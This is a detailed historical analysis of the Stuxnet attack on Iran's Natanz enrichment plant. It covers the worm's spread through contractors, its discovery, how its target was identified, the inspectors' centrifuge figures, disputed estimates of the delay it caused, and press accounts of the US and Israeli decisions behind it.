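| 14 April 2010 | Foolad Technic | 26 April 2010 |
| 14 April 2010 | Probably Kalaye Electric (three computers) | 11 May 2010 |
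| 14 April 2010 | Behpajooh | 13 May 2010 |

The dates are Symantec's; Kaspersky puts the Control-Gostar Jahed infection on 7 July.

Stuxnet infected Foolad Technic in June 2009, only twelve hours after its makers had compiled the file. Kaspersky concluded that nobody could have carried a USB stick to Isfahan so quickly, which would mean the attackers had some other way into the company's network. That is plausible, but Symantec cautioned that wrong clocks and time zones could distort any of these times. Symantec also found that one infected USB stick had gone into three computers at Kalaye Electric on the same day.

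The March 2010 version accounted for 69 per cent of the traced infections, all of which began at Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan. The makers also put the April version into Behpajooh in May, but it hardly spread even though it was almost identical, so the code alone does not explain the difference. According to Kaspersky, the March version spread because it passed from Behpajooh to another network on 24 April, most likely that of Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh had many computers and did business with dozens of other companies, and by July this branch of the infection had reached firms in Russia and Belarus. Kaspersky found no sign that the worm left Neda, another infected company.

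The 69 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on which copies people happened to find. Very few copies of the 2009 version survived, perhaps because later versions had replaced them. But only a very skewed sample would overturn the main finding, that the worm started in contractors' offices and that much of its spread came through one unlucky connection.

### Why a quiet tool gave way to a noisy one

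Langner told Dark Reading in 2013 that the order of the two attacks was counterintuitive. Stuxnet's makers went from an extremely stealthy attack to a simpler one that was much easier to detect, whereas one would expect attackers to start with something simple and refine it. He suggested that the makers had lost access to the plant, that different people had taken over, and that avoiding detection had come to matter less.

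The best-supported explanation is that the attackers lost their access to Natanz. Langner had proposed this from the code alone, and *de Volkskrant*'s investigation later supplied a possible cause. Cyber Daily, summarising the newspaper's findings, reports that the CIA and Mossad lost their way into the plant when Erik van Sabben, the Dutch engineer said to have delivered the earlier version, died in January 2009. The investigation drew on dozens of interviews, 19 of them with people who work for the Dutch security service, according to DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). The new version appeared five months after van Sabben's death, and its makers first targeted contractors, which is consistent with their needing someone else to carry it in unknowingly.

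Losing an insider could also explain the change of payload. The valve attack depended on the exact arrangement of valves and sensors, and Langner points out that a small change to the plant could have made it useless. Without anyone to report such changes, the attackers were better off with an attack that needed little more than the right converters running at the right speed. Langner adds that a self-copying worm had another advantage, since it might reach secret nuclear sites that the attackers did not know about.

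The earlier version's expiry dates fit this theory poorly, however. McDonald and colleagues found that it was set to stop contacting its makers' servers on 11 January 2009 and to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. It was already in circulation in November 2007, so the makers had chosen these dates more than a year before van Sabben died. They compiled the replacement twelve days before the earlier version was due to stop spreading. They may well have planned a successor all along, and his death may have determined only how they had to deliver it.

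Other evidence suggests that the attackers were preparing the speed attack before he died. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a New York Times article based on interviews with officials, Sanger (2012) reports that before President Bush left office in January 2009, American laboratories had broken test centrifuges by abruptly changing their speed. The same officials said there had been no wholesale destruction at Natanz by then. McDonald and colleagues, who looked only at the code, also thought the valve attack had probably fallen short of its makers' goals. If so, the attackers had a reason to switch to the speed attack whether or not they still had an insider.

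The code offers some support for the theory that new people took over. McDonald and colleagues found that the earlier version was partly built on the same code base as Flame, a large espionage tool, while versions 1.x relied mainly on a different base, Tilded. They thought the two bases were different enough to suggest different developers. But the later team also rewrote parts of the earlier code for its own base, so the two groups were evidently sharing work, and they may have been under the same command.

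Langner guessed that control had moved to Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Other reports blame Israel. In Sanger's account, officials told President Obama in 2010 that they thought the Israelis had modified the worm, and Vice President Biden said the Israelis had gone too far. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* reports that Mossad used the later versions more aggressively than its American partners advised, possibly because the insider had lost his access. The sources for these reports have an interest in who gets the blame, but their accounts suggest that the partners disagreed about risk, which a simple handover to the NSA would not explain.

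Finally, Langner suggests that the attackers had stopped worrying much about discovery. He lists advantages they might have seen in it, such as showing the world what a superpower could do with such a weapon before a rival did. His best evidence is that they carelessly left the old valve attack inside the new versions, disabled but largely intact, where it gave researchers their best clue to the target. He thinks the quiet older version might have stayed undetected if the noisy newer one had not been found.

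But the makers stole certificates, showed engineers clean copies of the controller program and made the worm delete itself from USB sticks, which they would hardly have done if they did not mind being caught. The suggestion also does not fit Sanger's account of a tense White House meeting after the worm became public, where Obama asked whether to shut the operation down. The makers seem not to have wanted discovery but to have accepted a greater risk of it, probably because they wanted results and could no longer deliver the software by hand.

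### The dispute over the escape

The officials who spoke to Sanger said that an error in the code let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges at Natanz. By their account, when the engineer left and went online, the worm did not detect that it was outside the plant and began copying itself around the world. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2012), Sanger said that he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first assumed that intelligence officials had released the worm outside the plant to get it in.

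Langner lists this story among the misconceptions about Stuxnet and says it cannot be true. An infected controller held only the payload, not the code that spreads between Windows computers, so a laptop could not catch the worm from it. This rules out the jump the officials described, though an engineer's laptop might still have caught the worm from another Windows computer inside the plant.

The infection logs are stronger evidence against the story. cyberinfocts' *Iranian contractor named as Stuxnet* (2014), a repost of a press report, quotes Symantec's Liam O Murchu as saying that every sample the company had seen "originated outside of Natanz" and could be traced to specific companies that worked in industrial control. So Sanger's first assumption fit the evidence better than the version his sources gave him. The dates do not fit that version either. The officials placed the escape in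 the summer of 2010, shortly after a new variant entered Natanz, but by then the worm had been on contractors' networks for a year and had spread from Behpajooh to the steelmaker.

The logs don't completely rule out an escape from Natanz, because they cover only the copies that people recovered, and a copy that started at a contractor could have passed through Natanz on its way elsewhere. But the worm could have spread this widely without an escape. Contractors who worked at Natanz also took their laptops to other clients, some of whose networks extended across borders through remote connections. The worm spread over those connections as it would over a local network.

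Analysts disagree about whether the spread was a mistake. Kaspersky blames errors or design flaws. Symantec thinks the attackers might have accepted infections elsewhere as necessary to reach a computer behind an air gap. Langner argues that they expected the spread, since they built the worm to report the names and addresses of infected computers to their servers. The makers clearly meant the worm to travel through companies they did not control, but the limits they gave it suggest that they did not expect it to travel so far. The officials who spoke of an error may have meant this misjudgement, or they may have preferred to blame a programming slip, possibly an Israeli one, rather than admit that their own side had knowingly taken a risk.

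In either case, the makers could not undo it. They could use their servers to send new code to infected computers that were online, but Langner found nothing in the worm that could remove the malicious program from a controller. To call off the attack at Natanz, somebody would have had to tell the Iranians to reload their controllers from a clean computer.

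## 2010 to 2011: discovery, identification of the target and the damage done

On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported a malicious program that spread through the Windows shortcut flaw and named it RootkitTmphider. Sergey Ulasen, an analyst who had graduated four years earlier, had found it. Kaspersky's *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011), published after he had joined that company, introduces him as someone few experts in the industry knew by name.

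Lindsay dates the public announcement to 12 July, when Ulasen posted it on a security forum. The makers then quickly lost their tools. According to Symantec's timeline, Verisign cancelled the stolen Realtek certificate on 16 July. The next day the security company ESET found a driver signed with the JMicron certificate, which Verisign cancelled on 22 July. Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw on 2 August. Another piece of malware, Zlob, had been using the flaw since at least November 2008 without anyone recognising it.

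Langner thinks the makers brought this attention on themselves. The 2007 version looked like an ordinary Siemens project file, or at worst a pirated one, since it lacked a copyright notice. The later versions carried so many zero-days and stolen certificates that even an inattentive analyst would have looked closer.

### From a strange worm to a plant in Iran

On 20 July Symantec began monitoring the traffic between infected computers and the makers' servers. The computers sent encrypted reports that showed, among other things, whether they ran Siemens's programming software. By 29 September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. About 60 per cent of the computers were in Iran.

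The true Iranian share was probably higher. New reports from Iran stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers, while reports from other countries continued for another five weeks. The count also misses computers that could not reach the internet, including any on the closed networks at Natanz. Langner adds that the block ended the makers' remote control of the worm.

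On 6 August 2010 Symantec reported that Stuxnet could write code to an industrial controller and hide it there. This pointed to sabotage, since a spy has no need to change how a valve or motor runs, but Symantec could not tell which machine was the target. In February 2011 the summary of its dossier still described the target as "likely in Iran, such as a gas pipeline or power plant".

Langner, a specialist in controllers, argued that the code was meant for one plant whose layout its makers already knew. The payload compared each controller's configuration with a stored description and left the controller alone unless they matched. Langner reasoned that an attacker who wanted to damage industry in general would not have excluded nearly every plant in the world.

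Identifying the plant took longer. Lindsay cites a newspaper that asked in a 21 September headline whether the target was Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station. Langner first assumed that the valve attack and the rotor-speed attack ran together, then that the simpler one had come first. He learned only years later that the more complex one had come first.

People who studied centrifuges made the link to Natanz. Symantec had found that the rotor-speed code looked for frequency converters from two manufacturers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Iran, and required at least 33 of them. In November 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, compared the frequencies in the code with what it knew about the IR-1 centrifuge. Albright and colleagues write that an official from a government that follows Iran's programme closely had told the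 Institute in mid-2008 that the machine's nominal frequency was 1,064 Hz, the exact figure in the code. A second official, close to the IAEA, said it was 1,065 Hz. The code's highest frequency also matched the rotor's breaking speed.

This match is persuasive because the interview gave the Institute the figure two years before anyone analysed Stuxnet, so the Institute could not have chosen the number to fit the code. The disabled valve code in the later versions provided another match, because it handled machines in groups of 164, the number in a cascade at Natanz.

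The argument still had a gap because Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used converters from either manufacturer. Even the IAEA did not know which converters the plant had. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's makers knew more about the plant's equipment than the inspectors did.

The discovery of version 0.5 in 2013 made it much clearer that Natanz was the target. McDonald and colleagues found that it read the labels engineers had given to each device, such as PV-A21-8-160 for a valve on centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21. It accepted only modules numbered A21 to A28, and public reports on Natanz already mentioned A24, A26 and A28. It was written for modules of 18 cascades, each with 15 stages containing at most 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20, 24, 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 machines, or 164 in total.

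### Thirty-one months

Stuxnet was in circulation by 15 November 2007, when version 0.5 was uploaded to VirusTotal. That was 31 months before VirusBlokAda's report and three years before the Institute publicly connected the software with Iran's centrifuges.

Private organisations did all of this work. A Belarusian company found the worm, companies and consultants in several countries analysed it, and a research group identified the likely target. Symantec also worked with computer emergency teams to warn the owners of infected machines. Symantec and Microsoft are American companies, so if the press accounts of American involvement are right, the US government either could not stop them from undoing its operation or chose not to.

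Iran seems to have learned much of the story from these outsiders. A member of its computer emergency team at the time told Langner that the team had done no tests of its own in 2010 and had been following his findings with curiosity. This is hard to reconcile with the official account. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that Iran had, through its vigilance, caught the virus at the very spot it was trying to enter.

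### What the inspectors counted

The first evidence of damage was public before anyone had found the worm. The IAEA inspectors' quarterly report on Natanz, dated 18 February 2010, showed that a large part of the plant was out of action. Albright and colleagues drew attention to this only in December, and The Christian Science Monitor described their analysis as little-noticed when it reported the finding.

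The main plant then had three modules. Iran was enriching uranium in nearly all 18 cascades of the oldest, A24, and was still building the newest, A28. The problems were in A26, which Iran had started to fill with centrifuges by early 2008. The inspectors recorded which cascades Iran was feeding with gas, which it was keeping under vacuum (where the machines usually spin empty), and which it had taken out of service.

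| Date | A26 cascades enriching | Under vacuum, without gas | Out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Between June and November 2009, Iran stopped feeding gas to half of the cascades that had been enriching. By the end of January 2010, it had disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades, which together held 1,804 machines. In A28, which had never enriched, it had emptied one cascade and was emptying another.

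Albright and colleagues concluded from these reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed by November 2009. This is an inference, because the inspectors reported the state of each cascade, not the number of broken rotors, and Iran may have removed some working machines too.

Even so, ordinary breakage would hardly explain the loss of 1,000 centrifuges. At a breakage rate of ten per cent a year, a module of 2,952 would lose about 300. If most of the 1,000 came from A26, that module had about three years' worth of ordinary breakage in a few months.

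### Why the count does not prove the cause

Bad manufacturing could have produced the same figures. Albright and colleagues considered whether A26 had received a poor batch of centrifuges. They thought it would be unusual for Iran to build its second module worse than its first, and a poor batch would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. They also considered whether A24's machines had come ready-made from Khan's smuggling network, which would make A26 the first module with Iranian parts. But the network would have needed to supply up to 2,500 centrifuges beyond the 500 that Iran and Pakistan acknowledge, and nobody has found evidence that it did.

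The timing fits Stuxnet better. Salehi said that "Westerners" had sent the virus to Iran's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which points to the summer of 2009, when the infection logs begin. He denied that it had harmed any equipment. But six days later President Ahmadinejad said that the attackers had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Both men had an interest in making the damage sound small.

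If Stuxnet broke these machines, the version of June 2009 did it, perhaps along with valve code that was still running on some controllers. Iran had disconnected the 11 cascades by the end of January 2010, and the makers did not compile their fast-spreading version until 1 March. VirusBlokAda noticed the worm because it exploited the shortcut flaw, an ability the makers added only in March, after the damage was done. The inspectors' figures for the following months show no second collapse of the same size.

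The evidence linking Stuxnet to the damage has several gaps. Langner points out that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. Iran had also bought converters from German and Turkish companies, and cascades using those would not have triggered the attack. That might be why A24 kept running, although Iran may have replaced broken machines there before the inspectors' next visit. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the damage in A26. It is the most likely explanation on the public evidence, but no one has shown a broken rotor and an infected controller from the same cascade.

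### More enriched uranium every month

Iran kept enriching uranium throughout. By the end of October 2010, Natanz had produced a total of 3,183 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, according to *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010). Output averaged 120, 116 and 133 kilograms a month over the last three reporting periods. Production rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the problems in A26 were at their worst. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

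Although total output was rising, after February 2010 Iran had to feed in more gas for each kilogram of product, which suggests that its centrifuges were working less efficiently. By November 4,816 of them were enriching, about a thousand more than in August, but the average output per machine had fallen by about a tenth, from 0.0313 to 0.028 kilograms a month. The fall may be partly an artefact, because many of the additional machines had been enriching for only part of the period.

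On 16 November 2010 inspectors found that Iran was not feeding gas to any of its cascades. Six days later it was feeding 28. A senior US official confirmed the halt to the Institute, but US officials would not comment on whether Stuxnet had caused it, and Iran did not explain it. Iran may have been dealing with new damage, or it may have stopped the plant to clean its computers.

### Estimates of the delay

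Published estimates of how far Stuxnet set Iran back range from nothing to five years or more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* attributes the higher estimate to the security company Kaspersky Lab and the lower to Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London. Barzashka (2013) compared the claims of success with the inspectors' data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, published in the RUSI Journal, a British defence journal. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University analysed the costs and benefits of the attack to test the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Her paper, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017), appeared in the journal International Security.

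| Source | Estimated delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Obama administration officials, reported by Sanger in 2012 | 18 months to two years | Internal estimates, method unpublished |
| Kaspersky Lab, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine | Possibly five years or more | No method given |
| Albright and colleagues, 2010 | A setback "at least for a while", with no figure | Inspectors' reports and Stuxnet's code |
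| The Institute's update, February 2011 | Slower expansion in 2010, but no halt to the build-up of enriched uranium | The same, with further analysis of the code |
| Langner, 2013 | Two years | His own judgement, without a published calculation |
| Lindsay, 2013 | At best a temporary slowdown in enrichment | Inspectors' reports, the Institute's analyses and studies of the code |
| Barzashka, 2013 | No setback | Inspectors' inventory of enriched uranium |
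| Slayton, 2017 | Less than three months | Cost-benefit analysis |

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare Iran's actual production with. Barzashka compares it with earlier, lower production and finds no setback, though she accepts that production might have grown faster without Stuxnet. Measuring a delay requires estimating how much faster, and the inspectors' figures allow a rough calculation.

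From November 2009 to August 2010, A26 had six fewer cascades enriching than in June 2009. At the plant's average of about 0.031 kilograms a month per centrifuge, the 984 centrifuges in those cascades would have made around 30 kilograms a month, or 300 over the period. Iran was then making about 120 kilograms a month, so it lost roughly two and a half months of production, in line with Slayton's estimate.

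The delay may have been longer if Stuxnet also kept the new module, A28, from starting. A28's 2,952 centrifuges stood idle throughout those months. At the same rate, they would have made about 90 kilograms a month, and Iran lost another seven or eight months of production by leaving them idle. Nobody has shown why Iran did not start them. It may have feared losing more machines, had other technical problems, or been in no hurry.

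Langner favours the last explanation. He counts about 4,000 centrifuges in operation in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock, and he thinks Iran deliberately kept a large reserve. But a plant with 5,000 spare machines can replace 1,000 broken ones fairly easily, which makes his estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran by two years hard to follow. He also thinks that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran by no more than two years, and he cites Pakistan, which lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. He does not explain why a limited attack should have delayed Iran as long as total destruction would have.

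Nobody can check the officials' estimate without knowing their method, and the officials had an interest in presenting the operation as a success. They may also have been estimating the delay to the whole nuclear programme, including the effects of sanctions and other sabotage.

Some of the sceptics' claims also go too far. RUSI's summary of *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* calls the idea that Stuxnet stalled Iran's programme "easily refuted", whereas the article's abstract calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". The abstract is more accurate, because rising output does not rule out a slowdown. The public figures support a loss of two or three months of production if Stuxnet caused the damage in A26, and perhaps most of a year if it also delayed A28, but not two years.

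### What the attack cost

Lindsay uses Stuxnet to argue against what he calls the Cyber Revolution thesis, which holds that the internet favours weaker states, makes attack easier than defence and undermines deterrence by hiding the attacker. He argues that two powerful states needed a great deal of skill and preparation to inflict limited damage on a weaker one.

The programming was a modest part of the effort. Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers could have written Stuxnet in about six months, with others to test the code and manage the work. The makers also had to know the plant in detail and test their attacks. Langner argues that they must have had a working cascade of IR-1s filled with uranium hexafluoride, because changes in pressure or speed affect empty centrifuges quite differently.

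Slayton estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions on its defence. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, says that intelligence was the main expense. Engineers often pass on the knowledge needed to run a plant without writing it down. Hackers cannot steal that knowledge from a computer, so the attackers needed human spies, who are expensive and can be caught.

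Slayton (2017), replying to the political scientist Brandon Valeriano in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, describes these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates that she made partly to show how uncertain any such estimate is. Valeriano had objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton answered that scholars also study atypical events such as Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis because of their influence. That justifies studying Stuxnet, but it does not show that other attacks have similar costs.

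The operation may have been worth its high cost even if the delay was short. Slayton measures the balance between attack and defence by comparing each side's benefit minus its cost, and she estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth $2.5 billion, several times what the attackers probably spent. The comparison is crude, since delaying a programme is not the same as ending it for three months. But it supports Slayton's point that leaders on either side were unlikely to worry much about the cost.

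Langner agrees that Stuxnet took the resources of a state. When he calls digital weapons "dirt cheap", he is comparing them with conventional weapons.

### Engineers who stopped trusting their instruments

Langner describes Stuxnet as a "low-yield weapon". He thinks its makers wanted both to wear out centrifuges and to leave Iran's engineers unable to understand their own control system. Control engineers find unexplained failures especially frustrating, and he says they call the search for a cause "chasing a demon in the machine".

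There is some evidence that this worked for a time. Citing Sanger's book on the operation, Aanonsen writes in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025) that the managers at Natanz blamed human error. In Sanger's newspaper account, officials said that Iran shut down whole cascades to look for faults after a few machines failed, and that it dismissed staff. He also reported that the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

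The inspectors' reports are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In November 2009, twelve of A26's cascades were under vacuum with no gas going in, as one would expect if the engineers were looking for a fault they could not find. Some of the lost production may therefore have come from engineers idling working machines as a precaution, a loss that a count of replaced centrifuges would not include.

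Langner claims more than this when he contrasts Iran, which took over ten years to produce enriched uranium successfully, with Pakistan, which took two. Most of Iran's difficulties came before Stuxnet reached Natanz, so they are weak evidence of its effect. And once security companies had explained the worm, the engineers could attribute their mysterious failures to it rather than to their own incompetence. Barzashka argues that the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its nuclear sites, which would make another attack of this kind harder.

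### Time for diplomacy and the threat of an Israeli air strike

The attack was meant to do more than delay enrichment. Aanonsen, relying mainly on Sanger and Zetter, writes that Israel was pressing the Bush administration to strike Natanz, and that Bush asked for an alternative to an air strike or further talks. Slayton counts avoiding an Israeli strike among the American interests in the operation. The political scientists Jason Healey and Robert Jervis call it "pressure release" when a cyber attack lets a government act without conventional force.

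Israel did not bomb Natanz in those years, but there is no public evidence that Stuxnet was the reason. Israeli leaders had to consider the risks of a strike and their relations with Washington whether or not the sabotage was working. If Stuxnet did help prevent a strike, the effect was temporary, since Israel and the United States attacked Natanz in June 2025.

The case that Stuxnet bought time for diplomacy is also weak. Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme in an interim deal in November 2013, more than three years after VirusBlokAda's report, and by then its stockpile was almost ten times as large as in 2008. Losing a few months' production in 2010 cannot have made much difference to those talks. Barzashka thinks Stuxnet made a diplomatic solution harder.

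The belief that Stuxnet had worked may have mattered more than the damage. If Israeli leaders thought Iran's programme had been delayed by two years, they had less reason to attack at once, even if the real delay was two months. Barzashka argues that the same belief also helped Iran, because it could expand the programme with less attention from abroad while other governments assumed there had been a major setback.

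## 2012 to 2013: press accounts of the decision and official silence

On 1 June 2012 The New York Times published David Sanger's account of how two American presidents had approved the attack on Natanz. He had adapted it from his book *Confront and Conceal*, which gave the operation's code name as Olympic Games. Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick also attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel in The Washington Post that month. Both newspapers relied on unnamed officials, as did *Zero Days*, a 2016 documentary by Alex Gibney that added further claims. Nearly everything the public knows about the decision comes from these sources.

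The officials had reasons to talk. It was an election year, and Sanger said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2012) that they were arguing, as officials in every White House do, that the president had "acted decisively". He added that this did not make the facts wrong. He said he pieced the story together from the bottom up before approaching the government, which then asked him to remove some details, almost all technical. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former senior Justice Department lawyer, wrote in *Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel* (2012) that the newspaper had credibly attributed the attack even though it named no sources. The outline of the story deserves more trust than its portrait of a careful and resolute president, because his aides would have wanted him to appear that way.

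### The proposal and the wrecked centrifuge

In a 2012 radio interview, Fresh Air's *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats*, Sanger said that when the operation began, President Bush felt he was running out of options on Iran. The war in Iraq tied him down and had destroyed his credibility in accusing other countries of developing weapons of mass destruction. He expected little from negotiations, but he did not want Israel to bomb the plant or the United States to be drawn in. General James Cartwright, the head of US Strategic Command, came to him with several intelligence officials and proposed a weapon aimed at the controllers in Natanz. A Justice Department press release, *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty*, lists Cartwright's years in that command as 2004 to 2007, so he must have made the proposal by 2007.

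The attackers first sent in what Sanger calls a beacon, a program that mapped how the plant's computers connected to the centrifuges and sent the results to the NSA and its Israeli counterpart, Unit 8200. To practise the attack, the Americans built a replica of the plant at the Energy Department's national laboratories, using centrifuges that Libya had handed over after giving up its nuclear programme in 2003. Libya, like Iran, had bought its centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's network. The Americans kept the controllers and the centrifuges in separate places so that nobody working on them could tell what the whole project was for. They attacked the replica until machines broke, and somebody brought the rubble of a centrifuge to Bush in the White House Situation Room. According to Sanger, this convinced him to go ahead.

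The date of the test is uncertain. *Zero Day*'s chronology puts testing in early 2006, before Bush approved the operation, but Sanger gave no date in the interview. Kamiński's *Operation Olympic Games* (2020), a journal article that draws on Sanger's book, places the decision to use the worm at the end of Bush's term in 2008. That is too late for the first use, because version 0.5 was in circulation by November 2007.

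The reported test method also doesn't match the first version to reach Natanz. Sanger's sources said that the laboratories broke centrifuges by changing their speed, but that version closed valves. The laboratories may have tested both methods early on, or the officials may have merged a later test with Bush's original approval. In either case, Bush could learn from the rubble that computer commands could wreck a centrifuge, but not how long the operation would stay secret or what other countries would do once they found out about it.

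### Israel as partner and risk

Israel contributed the programmers of Unit 8200 and detailed intelligence about Natanz. It was also the country most likely to bomb the plant, and Kamiński argues that the Americans used the operation to discourage it from doing so. He writes that Israel asked in early 2008 for bunker-busting bombs, refuelling equipment and the right to fly over Iraq, and that the Americans refused but offered it a part in a sabotage operation. If Israelis had helped to write software that was already in use by then, this offer can hardly have started the partnership, though it may have enlarged Israel's role.

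BuzzFeed News' *U.S. Hacked Into Iran's Critical Civilian Infrastructure For Massive Cyberattack* reports that both countries had full and independent access to the source code, which would have let Israel change the weapon. BuzzFeed News had seen *Zero Days* before its release and had access to the film's research notes. An American source told the filmmakers that the two countries had built the weapon partly "to keep Israel from doing something crazy", and that Israel then used it alone in a way that exposed the operation.

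BuzzFeed News also reports that a version infected unintended computers in 2009, that NSA hackers then spent almost all their time secretly cleaning those machines, and that Israel released its more aggressive version several months later. If the clean-up happened, it might help explain why researchers recovered so few copies of the June 2009 version. It would also mean that American officials knew the worm could spread outside its target about a year before the 2010 crisis. However, the sources are unnamed Americans, who blame their partner, Israel.

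### Who knew and who did not

The operation began under military control. In NPR's *Secrecy Stifles Debate On Black Operations* (2012), Sanger said that Robert Gates, a former CIA director who became defence secretary under Bush, moved it to the intelligence agencies because he thought it had to be covert. This changed its legal authority from military orders to a presidential finding, a formal authorisation that the president can share with as few as eight members of Congress. Those eight are the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the intelligence committees.

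According to a review of *Zero Days* in The New York Review of Books, each time the NSA's operators launched Stuxnet, a CIA officer stood behind them and gave the order.

| Body | Reported part in the operation | Account |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and Unit 8200 | Designed the worm from the data the beacon sent back | Fresh Air |
| CIA | Gave the order for each launch | The New York Review of Books |
| Energy Department laboratories | Housed the replica and the tests | Fresh Air |
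| GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | Supplied intelligence, possibly without knowing its final use | BuzzFeed News |
| Eight leaders in Congress | Knew of the operation | NPR |
| Head of cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security | Apparently not told | The New York Review of Books |

Sanger was sure the eight leaders knew, but not how many others in Congress did. Ted Koppel, a commentator on the same programme, thought congressional committees were being informed about such operations but doubted that anyone was consulting them.

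Sean McGurk, who led cyber defence at the Department of Homeland Security, had to protect American power stations and factories from attacks like Stuxnet. When the worm appeared in 2010, he treated it as a threat from an unknown enemy and alerted the White House. Gibney says that the department spent millions of dollars "trying to protect Americans from their own government". In March 2012, before Sanger's article, McGurk told CBS's *60 Minutes* that if anyone had asked him beforehand, he would have "strongly cautioned them against it", because others could reuse the code or build something similar.

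The published accounts don't mention any consultation with Siemens or Microsoft, whose products the worm exploited, or with the two companies whose certificates had been stolen. Telling the companies would have endangered the secret, and they might have fixed the flaws. But Siemens confirmed to ProPublica that the same weaknesses existed at thousands of sites in the United States and elsewhere. By not telling the companies, the president's advisers accepted a risk on behalf of factories and utilities that had no chance to object.

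Nobody has published a legal opinion on the operation. Government lawyers presumably reviewed it, since a presidential finding is a legal document, but their conclusions are unknown. Sanger contrasted this silence with the treatment of drone strikes, where two senior officials had eventually set out the government's case in speeches. Nobody had given such a speech about cyber weapons, because the government had never acknowledged owning or using one.

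### Obama's approvals and his worry about precedent

Shortly before the January 2009 inauguration, Bush met Obama privately and urged him to preserve a few vital programmes. Sanger names two of them, Olympic Games and the drone campaign over Pakistan.

Obama kept both. Sanger told Fresh Air that every few weeks the operation's designers came to the Situation Room and spread out a chart of the Natanz centrifuges so large that they called it the horse blanket. They explained what the latest version had done and what they wanted to try next. Obama did not choose which centrifuges to attack, but he authorised each further step, so the decision to use the new weapon was a series of approvals, each following a report from the people who wanted to continue.

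According to Sanger's sources, the precedent troubled Obama throughout. The United States depended on computers for its power grid, stock exchange and air traffic control, so it had a great deal to lose if other countries followed its example. ProPublica's summary of the Times article reports that he also worried that terrorists and hostile states could use an American acknowledgment of the attack to justify their own. Secrecy could deny them that justification, but other countries could still follow the example once somebody had found the code. In PBS's *Congress Eyes Crackdown Over Leaks About Secret Programs*, Sanger said many people had told him that China and Russia had worked out from Stuxnet's escape that the United States had such weapons.

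Obama responded by limiting the attack. He kept asking whether the worm could cut off power to hospitals or to towns near the plant, and he wanted it confined to the nuclear programme. Sanger told NPR that the president hoped these limits would begin to establish rules for when a state may use such weapons. He recognised that governments cannot discuss those rules until they admit that they have the weapons. Computerwoche's *Obama ordered Stuxnet attacks on Iran* reports that Obama nonetheless went ahead because he had concluded that the United States had no other option against Iran.

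If these accounts are right, Obama foresaw the precedent clearly. He treated it as a reason for secrecy and careful targeting, but he still used the weapon.

### The decision to continue in 2010

In the summer of 2010, CIA director Leon Panetta, his deputy, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff went to the Situation Room to tell Obama and Vice President Biden that the worm had escaped. Sanger does not name the vice chairman in the interview, but the Justice Department's dates show that it was Cartwright. Cartwright, who had first proposed the operation, was therefore one of the officials who set out the president's options.

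The officials expected Obama to ask whether to end the operation, and he did. Sanger heard that Obama was calm and Biden much less so. The officials blamed the worm's escape on a programming error, but the infection logs contradict that account. Obama decided that the Iranians were probably still confused about what was happening and told the team to keep going.

This was a reasonable guess in June or July, but by late August Symantec had revealed that the worm targeted industrial controllers, and Iran had apparently cut the worm off from its servers. Stopping would not have undone the exposure, because companies around the world already had copies of the code.

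Sanger told Fresh Air that the attackers then delivered two more variants in quick succession, and that the last one destroyed just under 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges running at the time. The inspectors' figures do not fit this account, which makes the decision look like a success. They show the heavy losses months before the meeting and none on that scale after it. An undiscovered later version might have caused the halt at Natanz in November 2010, but Sanger's sources may simply have placed the 2009 damage after the president's decision.

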